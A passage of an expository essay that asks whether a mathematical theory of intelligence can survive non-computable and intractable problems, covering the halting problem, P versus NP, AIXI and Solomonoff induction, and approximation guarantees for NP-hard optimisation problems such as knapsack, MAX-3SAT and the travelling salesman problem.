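# Whether a mathematical theory of intelligence is possible when many problems are non-computable or intractable

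## The argument from unsolvable problems and the reply from approximation

A mathematical theory of intelligence would consist of definitions and theorems about how well an agent can choose. "Intelligence" here means only an agent's ability to make choices that effectively promote its goals in an environment it does not fully know and perhaps never could. The agent can be a person, a crow or a computer program, and its goals can be anything. Consciousness and language are not part of the definition, though an agent may well need language to make some of its choices.

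A mathematical theory of intelligence would include a definition of intelligence precise enough to compare two agents, and a standard of performance, such as the best result any agent could expect given the same starting knowledge. It would also include algorithms, each with a *guarantee*, which is a proof that the algorithm meets the standard or falls short by no more than a stated amount. These parts may be developed at different times. Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory of communication in 1948, proved how much information a noisy line can carry, and engineers then took more than forty years to design practical codes that came close to the limit.

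Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, asked in 2018 whether a mathematical theory of intelligence is possible. Kosoy noted that nobody expects a tractable mathematical theory of Rococo architecture or a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, but does expect a theory of intelligence, because Kosoy considers intelligence a more natural concept than either. A second doubt comes from computer science, and it would remain even if intelligence had a very simple definition. A perfectly intelligent agent would have to perform many tasks that no computer can perform exactly, or that none can perform in a reasonable time.

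### Problems that no algorithm solves

In computer science, a "problem" is a question with infinitely many instances, and an algorithm solves it only if it answers every instance correctly. A problem is *non-computable* if no algorithm can solve it, however much time and memory it has.

The standard example of an unsolvable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide, given a program's text and an input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input or run forever. No algorithm can do this, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computability.

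Suppose that a program H solves the halting problem. We can then build another program, D, which takes the text of any program p and uses H to determine whether p stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D loops for ever. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. Now suppose D is given its own text. If D stops, H must have output "runs for ever", which is wrong. If D runs for ever, H must have output "stops", which is also wrong. Both cases contradict the assumption that H solves the halting problem, so no such H exists.

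For each candidate H, the proof constructs a program on which H fails. This shows that no single method can be right about all programs, but it does not show that halting is usually hard to judge. Programmers judge it correctly every day, and anyone who runs a program that halts will eventually see it halt.

An agent meets this difficulty if it tries to predict by weighing every program that might be generating its observations and working out what each would produce next. Some of those programs will never produce anything more, and the agent has no general way to tell which. This is why no computer can run AIXI, an ideal agent whose predictions rest on this sort of weighing.

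The existence of unsolvable problems does not imply that thinking itself is non-computable. The halting theorem limits what any agent, including a person, can do perfectly, but it does not explain how people do what they can do. In *Will AI Succeed?*, the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2022) argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could establish that any part of cognition is non-computable, and that no proposed proof has gained the general acceptance that the halting theorem has.

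### Problems that no fast algorithm solves

Non-computability is a rarer obstacle than intractability. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson points out that almost all the problems people want to solve are computable, and that the question is which of them a computer can solve efficiently.

Suppose a salesperson must find the shortest route that visits 20 cities and returns to the first. There are 19 choices for the second city, then 18 for the third, and so on. Each route has the same length as its reverse, which halves the count and leaves about 6 × 10¹⁶ different round trips. A computer that measured a billion of them every second would need almost two years. With 30 cities, it would need about 140 trillion years. Dynamic programming, which stores the best partial routes and reuses them, is much faster than listing every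 route. It takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities, or about 400 million steps for 20, which a modern computer can do easily. But 2ⁿ doubles with every added city, and 100 cities would take more than 10³⁴ steps.

Complexity theory classifies problems by this kind of growth. An algorithm counts as fast, or "polynomial-time", if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a round trip of at most 1,000 kilometres?" belongs to NP because the trip itself is the proof, and a computer can check it by adding up the distances. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether the two classes are the same is the P versus NP problem, which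 is still open.

The hard problems are linked by *reduction*, the translation of one problem into another. For example, suppose a map shows n towns, with roads joining some pairs, and the problem is to decide whether a round trip can visit every town once using only those roads. This can be translated into a problem about distances by setting the distance between two towns to 1 if a road joins them and 2 if not. The shortest round trip that visits every town once then has length n if it can be made entirely by road, and at least n + 1 otherwise. A fast algorithm for finding the shortest such trip would therefore also give a fast algorithm for the road problem.

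Computer scientists have proved that every problem in NP reduces to the road puzzle, and therefore, by the translation just given, to the shortest-route problem. A problem with this property is called *NP-hard* because it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Many familiar tasks are NP-hard in their general form, including packing a suitcase under a weight limit and scheduling exams so that no student has two at once. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, explains in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that tens of thousands of problems reduce to one another, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

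Nobody has proved whether P equals NP. NP-hardness implies that a problem is *intractable*, meaning that no algorithm solves it quickly on every input, only if P differs from NP. Most specialists are confident that P and NP differ. Fortnow firmly believes this but does not expect to live to see a proof. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability at 96 per cent in November 2026.

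People often describe NP-hard problems as ones that take exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis made that precise for an NP-hard problem called 3-SAT, which asks whether some setting of n on-off switches meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. The hypothesis was that the time needed must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed multiple of n. In October 2026 OpenAI proved it false. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm's running time has an exponent that grows a little more slowly than n. That time still outgrows every polynomial, so P versus NP remains open, but "NP-hard" and "exponential" can no longer be used interchangeably, even as a working assumption.

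### Why speed is more than a practical matter

Aaronson argues at length that philosophers should not dismiss the time needed to solve a problem as an engineering detail, even if the problem is computable and an agent could therefore solve it in principle. The gaps that complexity theory studies are so large that they amount to differences in kind, like the difference between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. An agent that can read one such book has nothing useful in common with an agent that could read them all "in principle".

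Aaronson's historical example is a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. Gödel, Church and Turing had shown in the 1930s that no mechanical procedure can sort all mathematical statements into the provable and the unprovable. In the letter, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a given statement has a proof of at most n symbols. This problem is computable, since a machine could search through all strings of that length, but for n = 1,000 there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, far too many to search in practice. Gödel wrote that if a machine could answer in a number of steps proportional to n or n², it could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

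Aaronson concedes that the distinction between polynomial and non-polynomial growth is only a rough guide to which algorithms are practical. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but useless, while one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential but practical for most purposes. One defence of the distinction is empirical, since polynomial-time algorithms have usually been fast in practice. The other is that the distinction hardly depends on the details of the computer. This second defence matters more for a theory of intelligence, which should apply to agents regardless of the hardware they run on.

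An actual agent may also not face the difficulty these theorems describe, because NP-hardness concerns the *worst case*, the time needed on the hardest input of a given size. The *average case*, the expected time on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, can be far lower. Fortnow observes on the Computational Complexity blog that even if P ≠ NP, software could work perfectly well on the problems people care about, and that even if P = NP, the algorithm could be too slow ever to use. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) lists how often hard problems are hard among the questions behind a subfield called meta-complexity.

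Even enormous instances of an NP-hard problem can sometimes be solved exactly. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts how Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. Fourteen months later, after computation equivalent to about 85 years on one machine, researchers had proved that no shorter trip exists. This is consistent with complexity theory, but it shows that we learn rather little about how an agent will perform on the particular instances it faces from knowing that a task is NP-hard. Average-case results are more informative if the distribution they assume resembles what the agent will meet, but an agent that does not fully know its environment is badly placed to judge whether it does.

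### The argument and the reply

With these terms in hand, the case against a mathematical theory of intelligence can take the following form.

1. An intelligent agent chooses effectively for its goals in an environment that it does not fully know.
2. A mathematical theory of intelligence must define the best choices and supply an algorithm that provably makes them.
3. To make the best choices in every environment, an agent would have to solve problems that are non-computable or NP-hard.
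4. No algorithm solves a non-computable problem on every input and, if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm solves an NP-hard one on every input.
5. So no algorithm that a real agent could run makes the best choices in every environment.
6. So no mathematical theory of intelligence is possible.

Premise 4 is secure, apart from the few per cent of doubt about whether P differs from NP. Premise 3 is plausible if the range of environments is wide enough, since an environment can pose shortest-route problems or make the reward depend on what an arbitrary program does. One could resist premise 3 by narrowing the range, but one would then have to explain why the real world falls within it.

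The weight rests on premise 2, and it is hard to see why anyone should accept it as it stands. By the same standard there could be no mathematical theory of route-planning, and there plainly is one. Line 5 is itself a theorem about what agents can do (given P ≠ NP), which makes it an odd reason for thinking that there are no theorems to be had. The reply from approximation therefore replaces premise 2 with something weaker:

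1. A theory of intelligence needs a standard of performance and algorithms with a guarantee of coming close to it. It does not need algorithms that attain it.
2. A proof that a problem is non-computable or NP-hard rules out exact solution on every input. It does not, by itself, rule out a fast algorithm with a guarantee.
3. For enough of the problems that an intelligent agent faces, such algorithms exist.
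4. So the unsolvable problems do not make a theory impossible.

The reply can fail at the third step, and general reflection will not settle whether it does. For some optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find an approximation even slightly better than the one a standard method gives. This follows from the theorem that Aaronson (2026) reported in October in *The Mathocalypse*.

People pack suitcases and plan careers without solving anything NP-hard to optimality, and they usually do well enough. This shows that a physical agent can choose effectively, but it doesn't support step 3, because the dispute is about whether anyone can prove how effective the choices will be. A collection of habits could work even if no theory explains why, so someone who accepts line 6 of the argument can also accept that people handle these problems well.

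### Four meanings of "approximately solved"

The reply is also ambiguous, because "approximately solved" can mean at least four things. A guarantee of one kind need not imply a guarantee of another, so the reply needs to be tested separately for each meaning.

The most natural meaning of approximation is that the algorithm's answer is nearly as good as the best one. By June 2003 the researchers working on the Swedish route had shown that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units on their map, while Helsgaun's trip measured 855,597. As Eurasia Review notes, a better route could save at most 69 units, less than a hundredth of one per cent. That bound came from a long calculation about one map. An *approximation ratio* is more general, because it guarantees in advance, for every input, that the answer will achieve at least a stated fraction of the best possible value.

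Either kind of closeness suits a delivery firm but is of little use to someone who needs a yes or a no. In the road puzzle with 1,000 towns, a trip of length 1,000 would settle the question. A trip of length 1,001 is within 0.1% of that, but it doesn't show whether the shorter trip exists.

An algorithm can instead make random choices and give the right answer with high probability on every input. Suppose someone claims that the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers) is a certain third matrix. Redoing the multiplication is slow. A quicker test multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. A false claim passes one such test with probability at most one half, and passes twenty independent tests with probability below one in a million. These bounds hold for all matrices, even those chosen to make the test fail. The guarantee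 limits how often the answer is wrong, but not how far wrong it can be. Small chances of error also accumulate. An agent that makes 1,000 independent decisions, each correct with probability 99.9 per cent, gets all of them right only about 37 per cent of the time.

Being right on most inputs is a much weaker guarantee than being right with high probability on every input, because running the algorithm again on an input where it fails may not help. For example, if a fair coin toss decides whether a road joins each pair of towns, nearly every large map has a round trip that visits each town exactly once. A program that always prints "yes" is therefore right on almost all of these maps without solving the problem. Even a more meaningful guarantee of this kind no longer applies when the distribution of inputs changes, and an agent can change that distribution because its actions affect which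 problems it meets later.

Lastly, an algorithm can be right in the limit, which means that it keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the correct one, without ever signalling that it has done so. No algorithm solves the halting problem exactly, but one can solve it in the limit. It starts with the answer that the program runs for ever, then runs the program and changes the answer if the program stops. The answer changes at most once and ends up right for every program and input. Computer scientists call an answer of this sort *limit-computable*. No algorithm can work out, for each program, a time after which the answer is final, because one could then solve the halting problem by waiting that long and reading off the answer. An agent that has to act by noon can use the current answer, but it cannot judge how reliable that answer is from the guarantee that the algorithm is right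 in the limit.

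## AIXI: an ideal agent that no computer can run

AIXI is an attempt to define the best choices an agent could make if it knew nothing about its environment in advance. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2003) argued that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but conceded that no computer can run it. Because AIXI can be defined in one line but not computed exactly, it is a good first test of the reply from approximation. The result depends on which of AIXI's guarantees still hold for a computable approximation.

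### Predicting by a weighted vote of programs

AIXI's method of prediction goes back to work that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Suppose an agent has seen a string of bits, x, and wants to predict the next bit. Solomonoff's idea was to consider every program that could have produced x and to give more weight to the shorter ones. A program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the probability of writing exactly that program by tossing a coin for each bit. The total weight is Solomonoff's prior:

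M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum leaves out programs that only add unneeded bits to a shorter one. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), the share of the weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next. Suppose only three programs fit the data, one of 10 bits and two of 12 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 4 : 1 : 1. If the shortest program prints a 0 next and the other two print a 1, the agent gives 0 a probability of 2/3.

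This method has a remarkably strong guarantee. Suppose that some unknown process generates the bits, with probabilities that a computer could calculate, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates them. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that, up to a small constant,

expected value of Σ (predicted probability of a 0 − true probability of a 0)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K,

where the sum runs over all predictions, without end. If the shortest description of the process takes 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 347. A prediction that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to this total. The agent should therefore expect to make fewer than 35,000 predictions that bad, even in a run of a trillion.

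The reason is easiest to see when the process isn't random. The program that generates the sequence has weight 2^(−K), so the prior gives the whole sequence at least that probability. The sequence's probability is the product of the probabilities the agent gave to each correct bit in turn. Whenever the agent gives the correct bit a probability of a half or less, the product at least halves. That can happen at most K times, because the product would otherwise fall below 2^(−K).

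No computer can calculate these predictions. If one could, we could write a program that prints, at each step, whichever bit has the lower predicted probability. Its output would be a computable sequence with a finite description, yet the predictor would forever give the correct bit a probability of about a half or less. This contradicts the halving argument, which allows that only a finite number of times. Shane Legg (2006) used the same construction in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* to prove that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence on which it gets every bit wrong.

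A computer can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding a program's weight to a total once that program's output begins with x. The total rises toward M(x), but because of the halting problem, the computer has no general way to work out how much weight is still to come. A prediction is the ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can fall as well as rise. The estimate still converges, which makes the prediction limit-computable.

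### From prediction to action

AIXI adds actions and rewards. Hutter divides the agent's life into cycles, and in each cycle the agent performs an action and then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. A possible environment is now a program q that takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. Its weight is again 2^(−ℓ(q)). In each cycle, AIXI discards every q that conflicts with what has happened so far. It then takes the next action of the policy p (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises

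Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q), summed over all remaining environments q,

where V(p, q) is the total reward that p would collect in q from now until the agent's last cycle. In other words, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward, and its probabilities come from the weighted vote.

Suppose the three programs with weights 4 : 1 : 1 are now environments, and the agent has one button press remaining. The left button gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the other two. The right button gives 0 in the first and 3 in the others. The expected reward is 2/3 for the left button and 1 for the right, so AIXI presses the right button, even though it gives no reward in the most likely environment. If the agent had more presses remaining, the calculation would also include the value of learning which environment it is in.

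In 2007, Legg and Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence that uses the same weights. It scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Neither AIXI nor the score is computable. AIXI therefore gives a mathematical theory of intelligence a way to compare agents and a standard of performance, both of which it needs, but not an algorithm.

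### How far AIXI is from being computable

Some non-computable problems are harder than others. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is non-computable whichever universal computer is used to measure program length, and that finding the optimal policy for the wide class of environments AIXI allows for can be harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to determine whether there is a step at which a given program stops. The harder questions have the form "for every n, is there a step at which this happens?", such as whether a program stops on every possible input. Even a computer that could look up the answer to every halting question could not settle all of these.

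Part of the difficulty comes from ties. Suppose that action A is worth exactly 0.5 and that a computer's successive estimates for action B are 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. No finite amount of computing will show whether B is equal to A or slightly below it. An agent that only needs to be within 0.01 of the best value can take either action. Leike and Hutter call such an agent ε-optimal, where ε is the permitted shortfall. Finding an ε-optimal policy is still undecidable in general, but less severely so than finding an optimal one.

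The other part comes from environments that may end. The original definition of AIXI with an unlimited lifetime counts only rewards in histories that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, while another gives a single reward of 0.01 and lets the world continue. Under the original definition, the agent should choose the second action. Leike and Hutter changed the definition so that every reward counts when the agent receives it. With this change and a permitted shortfall, AIXI becomes limit-computable. The shortfall can shrink towards zero over time.

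A program that stops producing observations can be interpreted in different ways. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cole Wyeth and Hutter treat the missing probability either as the agent's death or as ignorance about what comes next, and develop a way to value policies under each interpretation. They also replace the sum of rewards with more general goals and show that an optimal policy exists if the goal is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make very little difference.

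A limit-computable agent has an "anytime algorithm", a program that one can stop at any moment to read its current choice. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must at least be limit-computable to be a useful guide to research, because ordinary computers cannot even approximate anything less computable. I think limit-computability is little more than a minimum requirement, because Hutter had already described the convergence as extremely slow and of no direct practical use, and the third step of the reply from approximation requires fast algorithms.

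### Limiting the programs

Hutter's own computable substitute, AIXI*tl*, considers only policies written as programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the reward the program will earn. Since a bad program could output a huge estimate, AIXI*tl* first searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs it finds proven never to overestimate. In every cycle it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

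This guarantees that in every situation the winning estimate is at least as high as that of any program within the limits l and t that has a short enough proof of honesty. Each cycle takes about 2^l · t steps. For a fixed l, the factor 2^l is constant, and complexity theorists usually ignore constant factors, but this one makes the computation impractical. If l is 100 bits, about enough for twelve characters of text, and each program runs for a millisecond, a single cycle takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. The search for proofs adds to this and normally takes far longer, because the proof that a program is honest is normally much longer than the program.

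Hutter lists other weaknesses. AIXI*tl* ignores a program that chooses well but cannot support its choices with a high estimate. It also ignores a program whose estimates are never too high if there is no short proof of this. AIXI*tl* may switch programs from one cycle to the next, so a program may have to continue a strategy that another one began, which Hutter compares to taking over someone else's game of chess.

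In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues gave up this generality in a program called MC-AIXI. It replaces the sum over all environments with a mixture of context trees, which predict the next bit from the last few bits, and it estimates future rewards from a random sample of possible futures instead of calculating them in full. Leike and Hutter cite it among the impressive applications that AIXI has inspired. But a context tree cannot detect a pattern that depends on bits older than the ones it uses, so MC-AIXI approximates AIXI only for a much narrower class of environments.

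### What unlimited computation would not fix

Even an agent with unlimited computing power could fail to do as well as possible, because it has to learn about its environment from the consequences of its own actions. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) called an agent *strongly* asymptotically optimal if the value of its choices converges to the best possible value in every computable environment. They proved that no such agent exists, provided that a computer can calculate how much weight the agent gives to later rewards.

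Their proof uses two actions, up and down. In the first environment, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing down for long stretches, because each stretch loses too much reward. The second environment is identical, except that after that point a long enough unbroken run of down unlocks a reward of 1 for every later action. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it behaves the same way in both and never unlocks the reward. From then on, its value stays at least 1/4 below the best possible. The proof applies even to non-computable agents, so the agent fails because it lacks information.

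A *weakly* asymptotically optimal agent only has to do as well as possible on average over time. It may keep exploring and making mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time. No computable, non-random policy can meet this standard, because we can write an environment that runs a copy of the policy and gives a reward of 1 for any action other than the one the policy chooses. The agent then gets no reward, although it could have got 1 in every cycle. Lattimore and Hutter constructed a non-computable agent that is weakly optimal for the most common way of discounting future rewards. It acts as if it were in the first environment on a list that fits its history, and occasionally explores at random in bursts of growing length. For some ways of discounting that give more weight to the distant future, even a non-computable policy cannot be weakly optimal.

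AIXI fails the weaker test too. Hutter had conjectured that it would be weakly optimal, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that in some environments AIXI eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter expect that adding bursts of exploration would fix this. They also observe that the contrarian environment is about as complex as the policy it defeats, and that the world doesn't generally seem to be adversarial in this way. Their reply is fair for most purposes, but less so for an agent whose environment contains other agents that can study it. Both definitions also have the odd consequence that an agent counts as optimal once it has fallen into a trap, an irreversible mistake, because it can no longer do any better.

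Another weakness is that AIXI's behavior can depend on the choice of universal computer. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and so do the weights in Solomonoff's prior. For prediction this matters little in the long run, because the data eventually outweigh the difference. If one language needs at most 200 extra bits to imitate another, the bound on total squared error rises by at most about 69. But an agent's actions partly determine what data it sees. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic" prior, which gives most of its weight to environments where departing from a chosen policy ends all future reward. AIXI with this prior follows that policy, even a bad one, as long as its expected rewards don't fall too close to zero, so it never learns that departing is harmless.

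The definition of intelligence has the same weakness. If we calculate the Legg–Hutter score with a different universal prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any given computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that this undermines all the existing optimality results for AIXI. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that stops AIXI*tl* from taking any action. I think these results weaken AIXI as a standard of performance more than its non-computability does. We may still be able to use an unreachable standard to judge which of two agents is better, but with AIXI we must first choose a universal computer, and the theory contains no rule for choosing one.

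### Legg's limit on powerful predictors

Legg proved that no computable method is nearly as powerful and nearly as elegant as Solomonoff's prior, at least if "powerful" means able to learn every computable sequence up to some level of complexity. For any n, some computable predictors eventually predict without error every sequence that a program of at most n bits can generate, but the shortest of them is itself roughly n bits long.

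The proof constructs a contrarian sequence for any given predictor. The program for that sequence is the predictor plus a few lines that flip its output, so it is barely longer than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence up to level n, the contrarian sequence must lie above level n, so the predictor must be at least close to n bits long.

Legg then proved that although powerful predictors exist at every level, beyond some level no one can prove that any particular program is one. The argument uses a program that searches through all proofs in a consistent system of axioms until it finds one that some predictor is powerful at level n, and then prints that predictor. The search program is short, since only the number n in it changes and writing n takes about log₂ n bits. But the predictor it prints would have at least about n bits of complexity, and a short program cannot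 print something whose shortest description is much longer than the program. So for large n the search never succeeds, which means no such proof exists. Legg estimates that this limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and computer, and concludes that developing very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental.

This apparent limit on the theory itself, as well as on the agents it describes, supports the argument from unsolvable problems much less than it seems to, because of another result in the same paper. One short, simple predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit some program can reach in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts with the first program, in a fixed order, that fits those bits. The sequences that require complex predictors are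 therefore ones that nobody could compute in practice, so an agent in the real world can probably ignore them.

The simple predictor, however, is too slow to use. After 50 bits of data, it would need about 5 × 10³⁰ steps to make its next prediction. Restricting the problem to sequences that a computer could feasibly generate makes prediction computable but still intractable.

### Whether a non-computable ideal can guide computable methods

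Hutter has defended non-computable theories by comparing them with theories in other sciences. In *Computability in Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post on a machine-learning blog, Hutter observed that each new fundamental theory in physics seems harder to compute than the last. One can apply Kepler's laws by hand, while quantum field theory requires drastic simplification before anyone can calculate much with it. Physicists found these theories by looking for symmetry and consistency, and worked out the approximations later. In chess, Hutter's other example, the minimax rule defines perfect play by working back from every possible end of the game. The rule is far too slow to use, but programmers built strong chess programs by approximating it.

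One reader objected that incomputability is easier to excuse in physics than in a theory of how agents should think. Computers are physical, so if a physical theory describes a process that our computers cannot simulate, we can try to build a computer that uses that process. A theory of how agents should think can't be excused this way, because the thinking has to run on something. The same reader thought that compromises forced by limited computing could reduce an agent's performance across computable environments by essentially arbitrary amounts. Hutter replied that this is equally true of chess, where approximating minimax plainly worked. I find the reply only half convincing. We know that approximate minimax works because chess programs win games with it, but their wins don't show that a theory can prove how well they will play.

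The objection has since become a question that can be answered mathematically. Several research groups have trained neural networks to approximate Solomonoff's method by having them predict sequences generated by many randomly chosen programs. The ideal predictor for this training is the weighted vote, but any real network falls short of it. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) measured the shortfall as η, the average number of extra bits the network would need to encode a whole sequence than the ideal predictor would, and asked how much of Solomonoff's guarantee remains.

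In the worst case, very little of the guarantee remains. For an environment with a description of K bits, the bound on total squared error grows from order K to order K + η · 2^K, and Li and Teng proved that infinitely many environments allow errors that large. For example, a sequence's opening might have a probability of one in a billion under the ideal predictor, and an altered predictor might give both bits equal probability for the million steps after that opening. The alteration adds at most one bit of loss per step, but only one sequence in a billion has this opening, so the average added loss is at most 0.001 bits. Yet in the environment that always produces this opening, the altered predictor does no better than chance for a million steps.

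On average over environments, weighted by the prior, the guarantee barely weakens. The extra squared error is at most (ln 2) · η, or about 0.0007 if η is 0.001. Li and Teng also covered the cases in between, where the environments that the predictor faces are at most C times as probable as they were in training. The extra error is then of the order of log C + C · η. The objection therefore holds for individual environments but not for the average, as one would expect from the difference between worst-case and average-case problems. However, the average depends on the prior, and so on the choice of universal computer. If two universal computers can each imitate the other with 20 extra bits of program, switching between them can multiply the term with η by up to 4²⁰, about a trillion.

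These bounds apply to a predictor that only observes. An agent that plans with an approximate predictor looks for actions with high predicted reward, so it tends to pick those whose reward is overestimated. Suwandi (2026) proved in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that if the agent reaches some situation up to, say, 1,000 times as often as it came up in training, the worst-case term η · 2^K can grow by the same factor. Suwandi also proved a more useful guarantee. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, the error in a plan's predicted value is at most the probability that the plan leads to a situation training covered poorly, plus a term that shrinks with the square root of η. If η = 0.001 and "poorly" means more than ten times as rare in training as under the plan, that term is about 0.06.

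Suwandi's result applies to a model of how the environment responds to actions. A network that learns from whole transcripts, with actions and responses mixed together, may not be such a model. Wyeth and Hutter showed in 2025 that even a universal predictor of whole transcripts need not have the guarantees of AIXI's mixture of environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a version of the theory for agents that are part of the world they predict.

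All of these guarantees also assume that η, the difference between the network's loss and the ideal predictor's loss, is small. Nobody can determine η from the network's performance alone, because there is no general way to calculate the ideal predictor's loss for Solomonoff's prior.

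## Combinatorial optimisation: how close to the best answer an efficient method can get

Combinatorial optimisation is the search for the best of a finite but enormous number of arrangements, such as delivery routes, timetables or ways to load a van. People can often prove that an answer is close to the best one without knowing what the best one is, whereas someone who approximates AIXI has no general way to measure how far the result falls short of the ideal. For some optimisation problems, people can also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a closer answer unless P equals NP. These proofs are the strongest support for the reply that a theory of intelligence can rely on approximation when exact answers are non-computable or intractable.

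The usual guarantee is an approximation ratio, such as 0.9 for a method that always achieves at least 90 per cent of the best value. For minimisation problems, computer scientists invert the ratio, so 1.5 means the answer is never more than 1.5 times the minimum. The achievable ratios range from almost 1 down to almost 0, even though many NP-hard problems reduce to one another. A reduction only has to translate exact answers into exact answers, so it can turn a nearly best answer into a useless one.

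### Three kinds of NP-hard problem

A courier has 100 parcels, each with a weight and a value, and a van with a weight limit. Finding the most valuable load the van can carry is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Suppose for now that every value is a whole number of pounds, up to £10,000. A program can then fill in a table that lists, for every total value from £0 to £1,000,000, the lightest load worth exactly that much. It goes through the parcels one at a time and checks whether the new parcel makes any entry lighter. This takes about 100 million steps, or roughly a second. The answer is the most valuable load in the table that is within the weight limit.

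The method is slow only if the values have many digits, because each extra digit makes the table ten times longer. So the courier rounds every value down to whole pounds. No parcel loses more than £1, and the whole load loses at most £100. If the most valuable parcel is worth £10,000 and fits in the van, the best load is worth at least that much, so the courier loses at most 1 per cent. Rounding to ten pence instead cuts the loss to 0.1 per cent but takes ten times as long. For n parcels and a permitted loss of ε, the program needs about n³/ε steps, which is polynomial for any fixed ε, so an agent with a knapsack problem can get as close to the best answer as it likes.

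Unless P equals NP, no efficient method for MAX-3SAT can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best answer above 7/8. The problem has the on-off switches and three-switch conditions of 3-SAT, but the aim is to meet as many conditions as possible. The condition that switch 4 is off or at least one of switches 7 and 9 is on, for example, fails for just one of the eight settings of those three switches. If a coin toss decides each switch, each condition holds with probability 7/8, so on average 7/8 of them hold. A program can guarantee this fraction by setting the switches one at a time, always choosing the position that gives the higher expected number of conditions met if coin tosses decided the remaining switches. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed amount more than 7/8 is NP-hard, even if some setting meets every condition.

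For maximum clique, it is NP-hard to guarantee any useful fraction of the best answer. Fortnow's example on the Computational Complexity blog is a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. With n users, a program can always print a single name, which is at least 1/n of the largest such group. Håstad and later David Zuckerman proved that, for every ε above zero, it is NP-hard to guarantee even a fraction 1/n^(1−ε). If n is a million and ε is 0.1, this fraction is about one part in 250,000.

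The travelling salesman problem is just as bad if the distances can be anything. The road puzzle asks whether a round trip by road can visit every town once, and its translation into distances gave each road length 1 and each missing road length 2. If missing roads have length 1,000,000 instead and there are 1,000 towns, the shortest trip has length 1,000 if it can go by road all the way, and at least 1,000,999 otherwise. An algorithm that always found a trip at most 1,000 times the shortest would return a length of at most a million in the first case and more than a million in the second, so it would solve the road puzzle exactly. With a large enough number in place of the million, the same argument rules out any larger factor.

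This proof relies on distances that no map has, because a traveller would avoid a million-kilometre road by going through a third town. If a detour is never shorter than the direct route, we can quickly find a round trip at most twice as long as the best one. Removing one leg from the best trip leaves a network that still connects all the towns, so the shortest network connecting them is no longer than the best trip. A fast algorithm can find that shortest network, and walking along each of its links twice, skipping any town already visited, gives the round trip. Christofides and Serdyukov independently lowered the factor to 1.5 in 1976. According to Computational Complexity, the next improvement came in 2020, when Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered it by 10⁻³⁶. Klein expects the true limit to be 4/3.

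### Maximum cut

Suppose that some pairs of radio stations interfere with each other and only two frequencies are available. The maximum cut problem is to assign each station a frequency so that as many interfering pairs as possible are on different frequencies. The stations are the vertices of a graph and the interfering pairs are its edges. An assignment "cuts" an edge if the stations at its two ends have different frequencies. This problem is also NP-hard.

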